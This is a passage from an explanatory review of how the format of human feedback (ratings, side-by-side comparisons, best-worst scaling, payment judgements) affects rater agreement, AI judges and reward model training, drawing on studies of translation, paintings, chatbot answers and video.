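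The experiments don't quite support ranking a new display and training above new wording, although the results suggest that order. Each intervention had its own comparison group, and the trained participants also answered a reworded question, so their results combine two changes. The statistical tests also compared individual choices rather than people, and each person in the training experiment made 50 choices, so ten people who happened to think alike could make an effect look more certain than it is.

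Training on total points carried over to a new game, but training on regret did not. This failure is the result that most concerns advocates of training, because their raters meet new subjects all the time. Regret is harder to work out, and people who had trained on it reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than those who had trained on total points. There was also less room for improvement, because people's untrained choices were already fairly close to the regret formula.

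Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant to steer people towards a third formula, based on the expected final score, but the question moved choices significantly closer to regret.

These results measure how closely people's choices followed a formula, but closer conformity did not always make the choices more useful for training. People who had trained on total points followed that formula closely, yet an algorithm that learned from their choices did comparatively poorly. The researchers blame the formula itself, since different sets of rewards can account for the same choices. After regret training in the new game, people's choices were no closer to the regret formula, but the algorithm learned good behaviour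 from them more often. A developer who checked only whether raters followed instructions would have misjudged how useful their choices were in both cases.

### A second answer against three graded examples

The remaining comparison involves only AI judges. In the MENLO project, Whitehouse and colleagues gave eight language models a detailed rubric and asked them to grade answers from 1 to 5. In the basic layout, the judge saw one answer. The researchers then tried adding either three graded examples (one poor, one middling and one good) or a second, ungraded answer to the same prompt, in which case the judge graded both answers.

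On average, the examples raised the judges' score for matching human grades by about 4 points out of 100, and the second answer raised it by about 9. The gap was wider for predicting people's preferences, where the examples added only 0.2 points and the second answer about 15. All eight models did better with a second answer than with the examples on both measures. When the researchers gave one small model both, the examples added just 0.6 points to its grading score.

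The response format stayed the same, unlike in the experiment on the neighbours' dispute. The judge gave grades in every layout and never had to name a winner, so the benefit came from seeing the other answer. The benefit also can't have come from extra information about what counts as good, because the second answer, unlike the examples, had no grade attached.

However, the test favoured AI judges that saw both answers to each prompt, because the human raters who supplied the correct grades had also seen both. A judge that saw only one answer had to predict grades that the unseen answer may have influenced. The advantage of seeing both might have been smaller if the human raters had graded each answer alone.

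Three examples in a prompt also don't amount to the kind of training that OpenAI gave the raters on its summarisation project. The MENLO result gives developers who use AI judges a good reason to show the judges two answers before spending money on graded examples. For human raters, it suggests a cheap experiment in which one group gets three graded examples, another gets a second answer, and both groups are scored against grades from experts who saw each answer alone.

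## Do side-by-side comparisons make raters more consistent?

Developers often collect comparisons because they expect raters to agree more about which of two answers is better than about what score each deserves. The best way to check this is to have the same people judge the same items in both formats.

The check must also measure agreement on scores and on direct choices in the same unit. If one rater scores two answers 4 and 2 out of 5, and another scores them 5 and 3, they disagree on both scores but agree on which answer is better. Researchers therefore convert each rater's scores into preferences, then compare agreement on those with agreement on direct choices. The conversion removes differences in how leniently raters score, as direct comparison does, so if raters still agree more on direct choices, comparison must have some other benefit.

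### The same people judging both ways

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting to judge 150 paintings. Each of three genres had five specialists, who judged every painting in it on brushwork, colour, composition, mood and overall quality. They first scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. When the researchers ranked the paintings by each expert's judgements, the experts' rankings agreed more closely for comparisons (0.795) than for ratings (0.697), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

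That gap overstates the benefit of a single comparison. Each expert scored a painting once on each quality but compared it with about 24 others, so the rankings from comparisons rest on far more judgements. A fairer test is to use the experts' scores to infer which painting they would have chosen in each pair they compared. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.373 for the direct choices and 0.306 for the inferred ones. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs in their direct choices and 29% in the inferred ones.

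The comparisons did better even though, when rating, the experts had a rubric that described five levels of each quality and could look back at reference paintings for those levels throughout. However, all of the experts did the ratings first, so they knew the paintings better when they compared them.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested professional translators, 8 working from Chinese to English and 10 from English to German. The translators judged machine translations of news in three formats:

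- They saw one translation and marked its errors, and the type and severity of the errors determined its score.
- They saw two translations and marked the errors in both.
- They saw two translations and only said which was better, or that they were about the same.

The same three translators judged each passage in every format. They agreed more about which translation was better when they marked errors in two translations side by side instead of one at a time. Agreement rose from 0.218 to 0.251 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.359 for English to German, but the gains were not statistically significant. When the translators only chose the better translation, without marking errors, agreement was 0.238 for Chinese to English and 0.240 for English to German. The researchers had collected the single-translation marks in 2023, a year before the others. They excluded one Chinese-to-English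 translator who marked far more errors than the rest, which removed 157 of the 377 passages.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 computer science students to judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers from an Anthropic dataset. Each student rated 80 answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same answers in pairs, choosing one or neither and saying how much better it was. Two students judged each item.

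In the paper's main analysis, raters agreed slightly more when rating answers than when comparing them. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the ratings figure measures agreement about how good an answer is, while the comparisons figure measures agreement about how much better it is than its rival. When the researchers reduced both kinds of judgement to A, B or neither, kappa was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons.

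The table puts these results together. All the figures are corrected for chance, but the studies used different formulas, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| What people judged | Preferences inferred from separate judgements | Direct choice | Marking errors in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese paintings | 0.306 | 0.373 | not tested |
| Translations, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.251 |
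| Translations, English to German | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.359 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.38 | 0.40 | not tested |

Direct choice did better in every row, but by less than 0.01 in one case and by 0.07 at most. The gains were smallest for translations and chatbot answers, which are closer to a rater's usual work than paintings are.

Rater agreement probably depends more on the material being judged than on the format. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.85 among eight people who compared how well captions matched their images, far higher than any figure in the table. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts agreed substantially more about three AI systems of clearly different quality than about six that included several similar ones. Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality, which may help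 explain their low figures.

### Marking errors in both answers

The largest gain in the translation study came when translators marked errors as well as making a choice. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, whereas translators who only choose must weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. They did not test this explanation.

Marking errors side by side also made individual translators more consistent. If two translations contain the same mistranslated word, a translator who marks it in one should mark it in the other. Translators' marks on shared wording matched in 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German when they saw one translation at a time, and in 68% and 79% when they saw both together.

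Some of that improvement is almost automatic, because a translator who can see both texts can copy a mark from one to the other. But consistency also rose between translations that the translators never saw together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. The researchers think that seeing comparisons may have sharpened the translators' standards. Another year of practice could also have contributed.

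In the Chinese-to-English work, translators marked a larger number of serious accuracy errors when they saw two translations together. The researchers reviewed 50 passages from one system and found that the translators had left many of these errors unmarked when they saw its translations alone. The English-to-German work showed no similar increase.

Raters who see two answers side by side can mark the errors in both instead of only picking the better one. This also records mistakes that the answers share and gives each answer its own score. Translators assessed GPT-4's German translations twice, next to two different rivals, and its standardised score was −0.29 one time and −0.31 the other. The rival made little difference in this case, but that is only mild reassurance for people who worry that comparison distorts judgement, because both rivals were close to GPT-4 in quality.

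### Ties can reverse the result

In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), six Microsoft employees experienced in judging search results assessed web pages for 51 queries. In one format, they rated each page on five levels from Bad to Perfect. In another, they chose the better of two pages and could not call them equal, although they could reject a page as bad. When one assessor preferred a page, a second assessor agreed about 76% of the time, compared with about 66% when preferences were inferred from ratings.

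The size of that gap depends on how Carterette and colleagues treated ties. Two pages that both get "Good" imply no preference, so they assigned one at random, and random preferences match only half the time. Assessors might have agreed more often if they had been made to choose between those pages. The researchers calculated that comparisons would still be significantly more consistent if agreement on tied pages was as high as about 70%, but that ratings would be significantly more consistent if it was above 80%.

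In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, whether comparisons or ratings produce more agreement depends on how agreement is defined. If two students agree only when they pick the same option, agreement is 59% for comparisons and 54% for ratings. If "neither" also counts as compatible with a preference for A or B, agreement is 81% for comparisons and 86% for ratings.

People also differ in how readily they declare a tie. Among the painting experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 26%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. Translators who only chose the better of two translations declared ties in 19% of Chinese-to-English pairs. When translators marked the errors in each translation separately, the resulting scores were equal in only 7% of pairs. Fewer ties are not always better, because a small difference in score between two equally good translations may come only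 from an error that the translator noticed in one and missed in the other.

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, call preferences strict if judges must pick a winner and weak if they may declare a tie. Anyone who compares agreement figures from two studies needs to know which kind each collected.

### Longer answers and vaguer questions

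Song and colleagues also divided the passages into thirds by length and measured agreement in each group:

| Average length of passage | Mark errors in one translation | Mark errors in two | Only choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, 13 words | 0.218 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Chinese to English, 28 words | 0.174 | 0.219 | 0.179 |
| Chinese to English, 53 words | 0.202 | 0.171 | 0.208 |
| English to German, 11 words | 0.193 | 0.361 | 0.314 |
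| English to German, 73 words | 0.096 | 0.276 | 0.233 |
| English to German, 129 words | 0.231 | 0.285 | 0.165 |

For the shortest passages, both side-by-side formats produced clearly higher agreement than marking one translation. For the longest, choosing a winner barely raised agreement for Chinese to English and lowered it for English to German. The groups are small, with as few as 34 passages, and agreement doesn't fall steadily with length. Still, chatbot answers can run to several hundred words, so results from single sentences may not carry over. A display that splits long answers into matching claims, as DxHF does, might preserve more of the benefit.

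How clearly the question is defined seems to matter too. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give a number for every item or to say which of two items had the higher number. They then converted the numbers into choices:

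| Task | Wrong or conflicting choices, from separate numbers | From direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between cities | 46% | 17% |
| Area of circles | 18% | 6% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 31% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 46% | 40% |
| Relevance of images to a search | 27% | 22% |
| Age of people in photographs | 17% | 13% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 31% | 29% |

For five of the tasks, the figures show how often workers were wrong. The tagline and image relevance tasks had no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with each other.

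Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare items by privately scoring each one and then subtracting. For example, someone may have no idea how many miles separate two cities but still be confident that another pair is further apart. Asking for comparisons can therefore work better than asking for scores, even though any two scores also show which item is rated higher.

The benefit was smallest for taglines, which workers judged on originality, clarity and relevance. Of the tasks, this one is the most like rating a chatbot's answer. Raters often don't share a standard for "better" the way they do for "further", and comparing items doesn't give them one.

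This may be why Dsouza and Kovatchev's students gained so little. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions generic and did not define quality, so that students could interpret it for themselves. The painting experts had a written description of every quality they judged. However, their gain from comparison tended to be larger for mood and overall quality, arguably the vaguest of the five, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly.

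Expertise is a less convincing explanation. Untrained online workers benefited from comparison in Shah and colleagues' study, while professional translators gained little when they only chose between options. None of these studies had experts and novices rate the same items in both formats, so they can't isolate the effect of expertise. Song and colleagues suggest that comparison might help crowd workers more than it helped their translators.

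An item's difficulty also changes between formats. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the items on which students strongly disagreed in one format overlapped little with those in the other (0.25, where 1 would be complete overlap). Some mismatch is inevitable with only two students per item, since a careless click can make an easy item look contentious. But a developer who uses disagreement in one format to identify ambiguous prompts shouldn't expect the same prompts to produce disagreement in the other.

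### Time and cost per label

Raters can usually choose between two items faster than they can score one. In Carterette and colleagues' study, the median comparison of two web pages took 2.87 seconds, while the median rating of one page took 6.33 seconds. Familiarity explains part of the difference, because the interface kept the preferred page on screen for the next comparison. When a page was new to the assessor, a comparison took 3.89 seconds, which is still faster than rating a single page.

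Each comparison is faster than a rating, but comparing every pair can take longer overall when there are many items to rank. Rating 15 pages takes about 95 seconds at the median speed, while comparing all 105 pairs would take about 300. Carterette and colleagues reduced the comparisons to about 40 judgements, or some 115 seconds, with two shortcuts. Assessors who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C more than 99% of the time, so software could infer many results. Once an assessor had called a page bad, the software could also assume that every acceptable page was better.

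Comparisons don't add work when a developer has only two answers to each prompt, since one comparison replaces two ratings. They do when the developer wants to rank many answers or find small differences between them. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 on comparisons. One expert's ranking correlated with the ranking from all five experts at 0.86 when both came from comparisons and 0.79 when both came from ratings. But each expert spent roughly seven hours comparing and half an hour rating. With the same total time, ratings from more experts might have closed the gap.

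Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking errors in one. Choosing between translations had a small effect on agreement, and it doesn't give developers a list of errors to fix.

Shah and colleagues worked out how speed and precision trade off. A comparison has two possible results, while a rating from 0 to 100 has 101, so a single comparison usually contains less information. Suppose people make n ratings, spread evenly over d items, and the random error in each rating has variance σ². The average squared error in an item's final score is then

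dσ²/n

With 50 items and 500 ratings, each item gets ten ratings and the error is a tenth of σ². The error from comparisons also shrinks in proportion to d/n, but it depends on how noisy people's choices are and how far apart the items lie. Comparisons therefore give more accurate scores only if they are sufficiently less noisy than ratings. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers before paying for the rest, which is practical for factual questions but harder for matters of taste.

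### Choosing the best and worst of four

Best-worst scaling collects more comparisons per screen than showing raters one pair at a time. A rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C rank above D. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the percentage of times raters chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

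In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale by having online workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. They collected about 64,000 judgements with each method, split them randomly in half and measured how closely the rankings from the two halves agreed. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. When workers rated the same term again, they changed their score 37% of the time.

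The difference was much larger for difficult phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and only 0.17 with ratings.

Best-worst scaling also reached a correlation of 0.95 with three judgements per term, where ratings needed ten. That is 70% fewer judgements, but each one shows four terms, so raters read twelve terms for every ten they would read with ratings. The extra reading hardly matters for single words. With long chatbot answers, reading takes up much of the time, so best-worst scaling could end up saving none. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the methods at equal numbers of judgements and did not measure the effort each judgement took.

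Best-worst scaling has had mixed results on longer texts. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) compared it with a rating scale for checking whether summaries were faithful to their sources. On one dataset, best-worst scaling raised agreement from 0.04 to 0.16 and the correlation between split halves from 0.46 to 0.88. On the other, agreement rose only from 0.22 to 0.25, and the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.90. The rating scale had worked badly on the first dataset and well on the second, so a developer may gain little by replacing a rating scale that already gives stable results.

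### When a new layout lowers agreement

Comparison interfaces can differ greatly. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) studied six trained annotators at Google who had spent six months picking the best of five summaries. The researchers interviewed them about the interface and built a new one with more readable text, which also let annotators click a word to highlight it throughout the article and summaries.

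Average agreement fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. The task had also changed, with annotators ranking as many of the top summaries as they wished instead of picking one. They also had far less practice with the new tool, and agreement over the last 100 judgements was 0.52. The pilot can't separate the effects of layout, task and unfamiliarity, but it suggests that a developer who tests a new interface for only a few days may reject a good one.

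Asking raters whether they like a tool is not a reliable test either. All six annotators said highlighting was useful, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that some may have praised the interface because they worked for the people who built it.

### Consistency among AI judges

AI judges can also become more consistent when they compare answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliably a single AI judge could tell AI systems apart if it had unlimited questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the limit was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the set of questions, when current judges scored answers separately, and 0.986 when they compared answers, although the order of the answers affected their choices. But consistent judges can still be wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online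 Hate Speech*, two AI models that compared replies for coherence agreed with each other at 0.76, but neither agreed with human experts above 0.21. Some models matched the experts better when they scored replies separately (0.35 against 0.25 in one case), but that test may have favoured separate scoring because the researchers had inferred the experts' preferences from ratings.

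## Do ratings and comparisons train different reward models?

Small differences in rater agreement matter less if a reward model learns the same thing from ratings as from comparisons. The finished model gives each answer a single score either way, but the label format affects how training sets that score.

### Two ways to fit a score

Developers who have ratings usually train the reward model by regression, which means bringing its output for each answer as close as possible to the raters' scores. If the model outputs r and a rater gave z, the penalty is

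(r − z)²

Developers who have comparisons usually use the Bradley-Terry penalty, which depends only on the gap between two answers' scores.

These two methods can rank the same answers differently even when every rater is perfectly consistent. In the question about when the Earth is closest to the Sun, answer A gives a fluent explanation for July, and answer C gives the right month and mentions the tilt of the axis. Suppose three raters judge them:

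| Rater | Score for A | Score for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows no astronomy | 5 | 4 | A |
| Knows no astronomy | 5 | 4 | A |
| Knows the right month | 1 | 5 | C |

The regression penalty is smallest when the model outputs each answer's average score, 3.67 for A and 4.33 for C, so C ranks higher. A beats C in two out of three comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry penalty is smallest when the model gives A a two-thirds chance of winning, which means scoring A higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The reward model trained on ratings would therefore steer training towards C and the one trained on comparisons would steer it towards A, even though the raters hold the same opinions in both cases.

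Regression reflects how strongly the third rater objects to A, while Bradley-Terry training only counts votes. But regression doesn't always favour the correct answer. With nine uninformed raters for every informed one, the averages would be 4.6 for A and 4.1 for C, and both methods would favour A. Regression also gives extra influence to people who habitually use the ends of the scale.

Ratings and comparisons also produce reward scores with different meanings. In the HelpSteer2-Preference project, Wang and colleagues trained a regression model on helpfulness scores from 0 to 4, and its outputs typically stayed in that range. Their best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, because comparisons determine only the differences between answers' scores. A developer who wants to discard every answer below some standard can set a threshold on the regression model's scores, but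 not on the comparison-trained model's.

### When the test favours the labels it resembles

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Online workers rated 1,000 answers on a scale of 1 to 7. Other workers compared the same answers in 500 pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, did both tasks on a much larger set.

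The researchers then converted the scores into preferences and compared them with the direct choices. The two disagreed in about 60% of pairs, both for people and for the AI judge, GPT-3.5, including pairs that tied in one format and had a winner in the other. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs for people and 9% for GPT-3.5. When both formats produced a winner in the human judgements, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

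Some of the human disagreement must also come from using different people for each format. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one worker's comparisons and the majority choice of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and comparisons is about 63%, so switching formats produced no more disagreement than switching workers did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second sets one group's combined verdict against another's, and combined verdicts should be steadier than one worker's. Using a single AI judge avoids differences between workers, but its choices can depend on the order of the answers. The researchers recorded a tie whenever this happened with GPT-3.5, and 47% of its comparisons ended up as ties.

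The paper's abstract mentions a case in which people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when they compared answers. Its appendix includes examples of the opposite. One prompt asked for a summary of a passage about a video game series. Workers who compared two summaries preferred one that copied the passage almost word for word, because it contained more detail. Workers who scored the summaries separately gave the copy 4 and the other 5, and one complained that the copy "simply copies the input". A few selected examples can't establish a general pattern in either direction.

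To see whether the feedback format affected training, the researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, using no human labels. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked its highest-scoring answer. Human workers judged these answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When workers compared answers directly, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the rating-trained model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When workers scored each answer separately, the two reward models improved on Alpaca almost equally, by about 5 points for the rating-trained model and 4 for the comparison-trained model.

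So the comparison-trained model had a clear lead only when people judged by comparing. Bansal and colleagues found a more symmetrical pattern when they used a different type of reward model and had GPT-3.5 judge the results. These are the win rates against DaVinci-003:

| How GPT-3.5 judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Trained on ratings converted to comparisons | Trained on direct comparisons |
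|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 47.7% | 46% | 42.0% |
| Comparisons | 43.9% | 45% | 47.3% |

The model in the middle column was trained on ratings but with the Bradley-Terry penalty. It still did better than the comparison-trained model under separate scores and worse under comparisons, so most of the effect comes from the labels rather than the training formula.

This makes asking which format trains better models partly circular. Someone has to judge the finished models, and if ratings and comparisons reward different qualities, judging in either format will tend to favour the model trained on that format. A fair test needs an outside standard, such as a fact researchers can look up, whether a program works, or people's choice between two whole models after seeing what each one does. A test made of pairs can still be fair if the better answer in each pair is known to be correct.

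### A noisy number or a noisy choice

A choice between two answers contains less information than a pair of scores, but choices were more often right in the crowdsourcing tasks that Shah and colleagues ran. A simple model shows how much more accurate choices need to be to make up for the lost information. Suppose each score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error with variance σ², so the gap between two scores has an error variance of 2σ². Suppose also that a rater privately scores both answers but reports only the winner. If the answers are almost equally good, that choice keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information that the two scores held about the gap. If the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the gap's error, the choice keeps only about 13%, because the better answer nearly always wins and the result barely depends on the size of its lead.

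For close pairs, one direct comparison is therefore more informative than two scores if comparing cuts the error variance by more than about 36%. For very unequal pairs, the reduction has to be much larger. Even when a comparison is less informative, it may be worth choosing because it costs less.

Shah and colleagues proved more generally that the better format depends on the size of raters' errors and the range of the items' true qualities, not on how many items or judgements there are. Their proof relies on the strong assumptions that each item has one true quality within a known range, and that errors are independent, follow a bell curve and are equally large for every person and item. It also assumes many judgements, spread evenly. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion.

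The proof doesn't establish precisely when comparisons become better than ratings. Even in the most favourable case, its bounds can guarantee an advantage for comparisons only if their error variance is less than an eightieth of that of ratings. Most real tasks will fall in the wide range where the theorem doesn't settle which method is better. The proof also assumes that each answer has one true quality, which is doubtful for many chatbot answers, since two people who disagree about how long an answer should be aren't making random errors around a shared value.

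Shah and colleagues also tested the formats against known answers. For three tasks, they repeatedly drew five people at random from each format and combined their judgements into estimates. The table shows how well the estimated order matched the true one, where 1 is perfect, and how far the estimated values were from the truth, after rescaling:

| Task | Match with true order: ratings | Comparisons | Error in values: ratings | Comparisons |
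|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between cities | 0.085 | 0.547 | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.304 | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 0.129 | 0.277 | 0.350 | 0.358 |

Comparisons recovered the order better than ratings did in every task. They also gave much better estimates of distance, but no better estimates of the number of spelling mistakes, which people can count. This is good evidence for comparison, because the correct answers didn't depend on either format. But the tasks covered only factual quantities, and the results combine judgements from five people, whereas many AI answers are judged by only one or two.

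Raters may also use the scale differently, but *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that even if they distort it arbitrarily, some methods that use their scores do better than any method that uses only the order of those scores. This is clearest when each rater sees a single item. There is then no order to use, so a method based on rankings can only guess, while one that uses scores can do slightly better. The proof doesn't guarantee a large advantage.

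### The same answers, labelled both ways

Before HelpSteer2-Preference, no public dataset allowed a fair test of the two training methods, because ratings and comparisons came from different prompts and answers. Wang and colleagues had human raters give both kinds of label to the same pairs, then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. The scores below are percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

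| Training method | Overall | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The model trained only on which answer won scored 1.5 points lower than the one trained with regression. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs where raters strongly preferred one answer, the gap shrank to 0.3 points, which is less than the likely sampling error on a test of this size. They concluded that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them.

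The reasoning questions come closest to an independent standard of correctness, because they pair correct mathematics and code with incorrect versions. Training on winners alone did best on these questions but worst on safety and hard chat questions. The overall average hides these differences, which could reasonably lead a developer to choose one method for a coding assistant and another for a general chatbot.

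Because the raters scored with both answers in view, this test leaves out the effect of seeing an answer alone, which could be substantial. Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for pairs of answers shown together, and the preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those implied by separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. (Their appendix is unclear about whether people or an AI judge gave the scores, and the 58% again includes ties.)

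In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 40 smaller models, using the same human labels. Regression did better on 37 of them, often by a wide margin. On a scale where guessing would score 50, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.2 with regression and 68.7 with Bradley-Terry training, while Falcon3-10B scored 85.9 with regression and 57.7 with Bradley-Terry.

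Results this close to guessing suggest that training failed, not that the comparisons were uninformative. Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry method, and the dataset has only about 7,000 usable pairs. Their setup also favoured regression. They ignored strength of preference, which Wang and colleagues had used to close most of the gap, and they used human comparisons to decide how to combine the regression model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. The safest reading is that regression is easier to get working on a small model with little data.

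Comparisons did better than ratings on a much larger dataset. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators compare 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos on picture quality, motion and match to the prompt, and also score each video from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on growing portions of the data. The Bradley-Terry version, trained on the comparisons, was more accurate than the version trained on the scores at every dataset size. They think this is because annotators could see differences between videos that had received the same score.

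But accuracy here meant how well each model predicted further comparisons by people doing the same task, so this result has the same circularity as Bansal and colleagues' results. A regression model could have learned exactly what its labels contained and still predicted those comparisons less accurately. The video result does show that developers who want to predict comparisons should collect comparisons, even when they already have ratings from the same people.

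### Minor flaws and dangerous mistakes

Some researchers argue that comparisons lack information needed for training, no matter how many a developer collects. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the best model from comparisons alone.

Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better poem. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about medical accuracy and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about style and prefers model 2. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data must choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

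Whitfill and Slocum reject one possible defense of comparisons, that the Bradley-Terry formula recovers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer. They argue that people would reject an obvious spelling mistake about as often as dangerous medical advice, and that most datasets compare each pair only once, so this frequency can't be measured.

A similar problem arises with a single prompt when people differ. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that choice frequencies generally can't identify the answer with the greatest total benefit, even when there are only two answers. Suppose two people each gain 2 units from A instead of B, and a third loses 3. The total favours A by 1 unit, and under the Bradley-Terry formula A wins about 60% of comparisons. If the third person loses 10 units instead, the total favours B by 6, but A still wins about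 59%. The formula's win probability levels off for strong preferences, so a severe harm to one person hardly changes the overall win rate.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. No money changes hands, and labellers reported that the question added roughly 6% to 10% to the time for each pair. Training then fits the gap between the two scores to the stated amount, w:

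(r_B − r_A − w)²

To test this, the researchers blended two models that differed on only three prompts, and let training adjust the proportions. Labellers judged the answers to each prompt by both comparison and payment, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, and training on comparisons did so 83% of the time. The two methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases. In those cases, the payment method matched the labeller's overall preference 92% of the time, and the comparison method 33%.

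Asking people to choose between whole models avoids the circularity, because neither training method used such choices. But the test covered only three prompts, a tiny fraction of what a chatbot handles, and people can't easily give an overall verdict on thousands of answers. The evidence was weaker when the researchers trained a real chatbot on about 25,000 payment judgements. On new pairs, the payment-trained model favoured the preferred answer 51.6% of the time and the comparison-trained model 51.1%, both barely above chance. The payment-trained model did slightly better on pairs that an AI judge classified as differing in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on those classified as differing in style (55.6% against 66.7%), which is the trade-off the method should produce.

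These results support recording how much better one answer is than the other, which a rater can do in a side-by-side layout. They don't support judging each answer alone, because a labeller who names a price sees both answers and is valuing the difference between them.

Comparisons could also supply some of the missing information if raters compared answers to different prompts. Suppose a rater ranks four answers from best to worst: sound medical advice, a polished poem, a clumsy poem, and dangerous medical advice. The gap between the two medical answers must then be wider than the gap between the poems. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparisons across prompts trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, in experiments where another reward model stood in for human raters. It is unclear whether people can make such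 comparisons sensibly, since it is hard to say whether a poem is better than medical advice.

### Training on both kinds of label

Wang and colleagues got their best results by using ratings and comparisons together. They first trained the reward model by regression on the ratings, then continued with the weighted Bradley-Terry method on the comparisons, and the model scored 93.7. Extending the change made in the second stage raised the score to 94.1. The gain over regression alone is small, about one point, but the raters had already read both answers, so the second label took relatively little extra work.

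*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to combine ratings and comparisons. It proves that reducing the error in individual scores also limits how often a model puts pairs of answers in the wrong order. For example, if every score is within 0.3 of the true value, the model can't reverse two answers whose true scores differ by more than 0.6. It can still reverse answers with closer scores, and a comparison may add information in those cases, as when raters consistently preferred one of two answers they had scored equally.

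Comparisons of close pairs are unstable, however. Ratings can also be noisy at the border between two levels, such as 3 and 4, according to *SoliReward* (2025), which deals with video. For comparisons, a tie option partly solves the problem if the training method can use ties. Liu and colleagues used a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with a setting that controls how likely ties are. At the value they chose, it predicts a tie two times out of three when the scores are equal. The ordinary formula had given many tied pairs of videos clearly different scores, while the version with ties kept those scores close.

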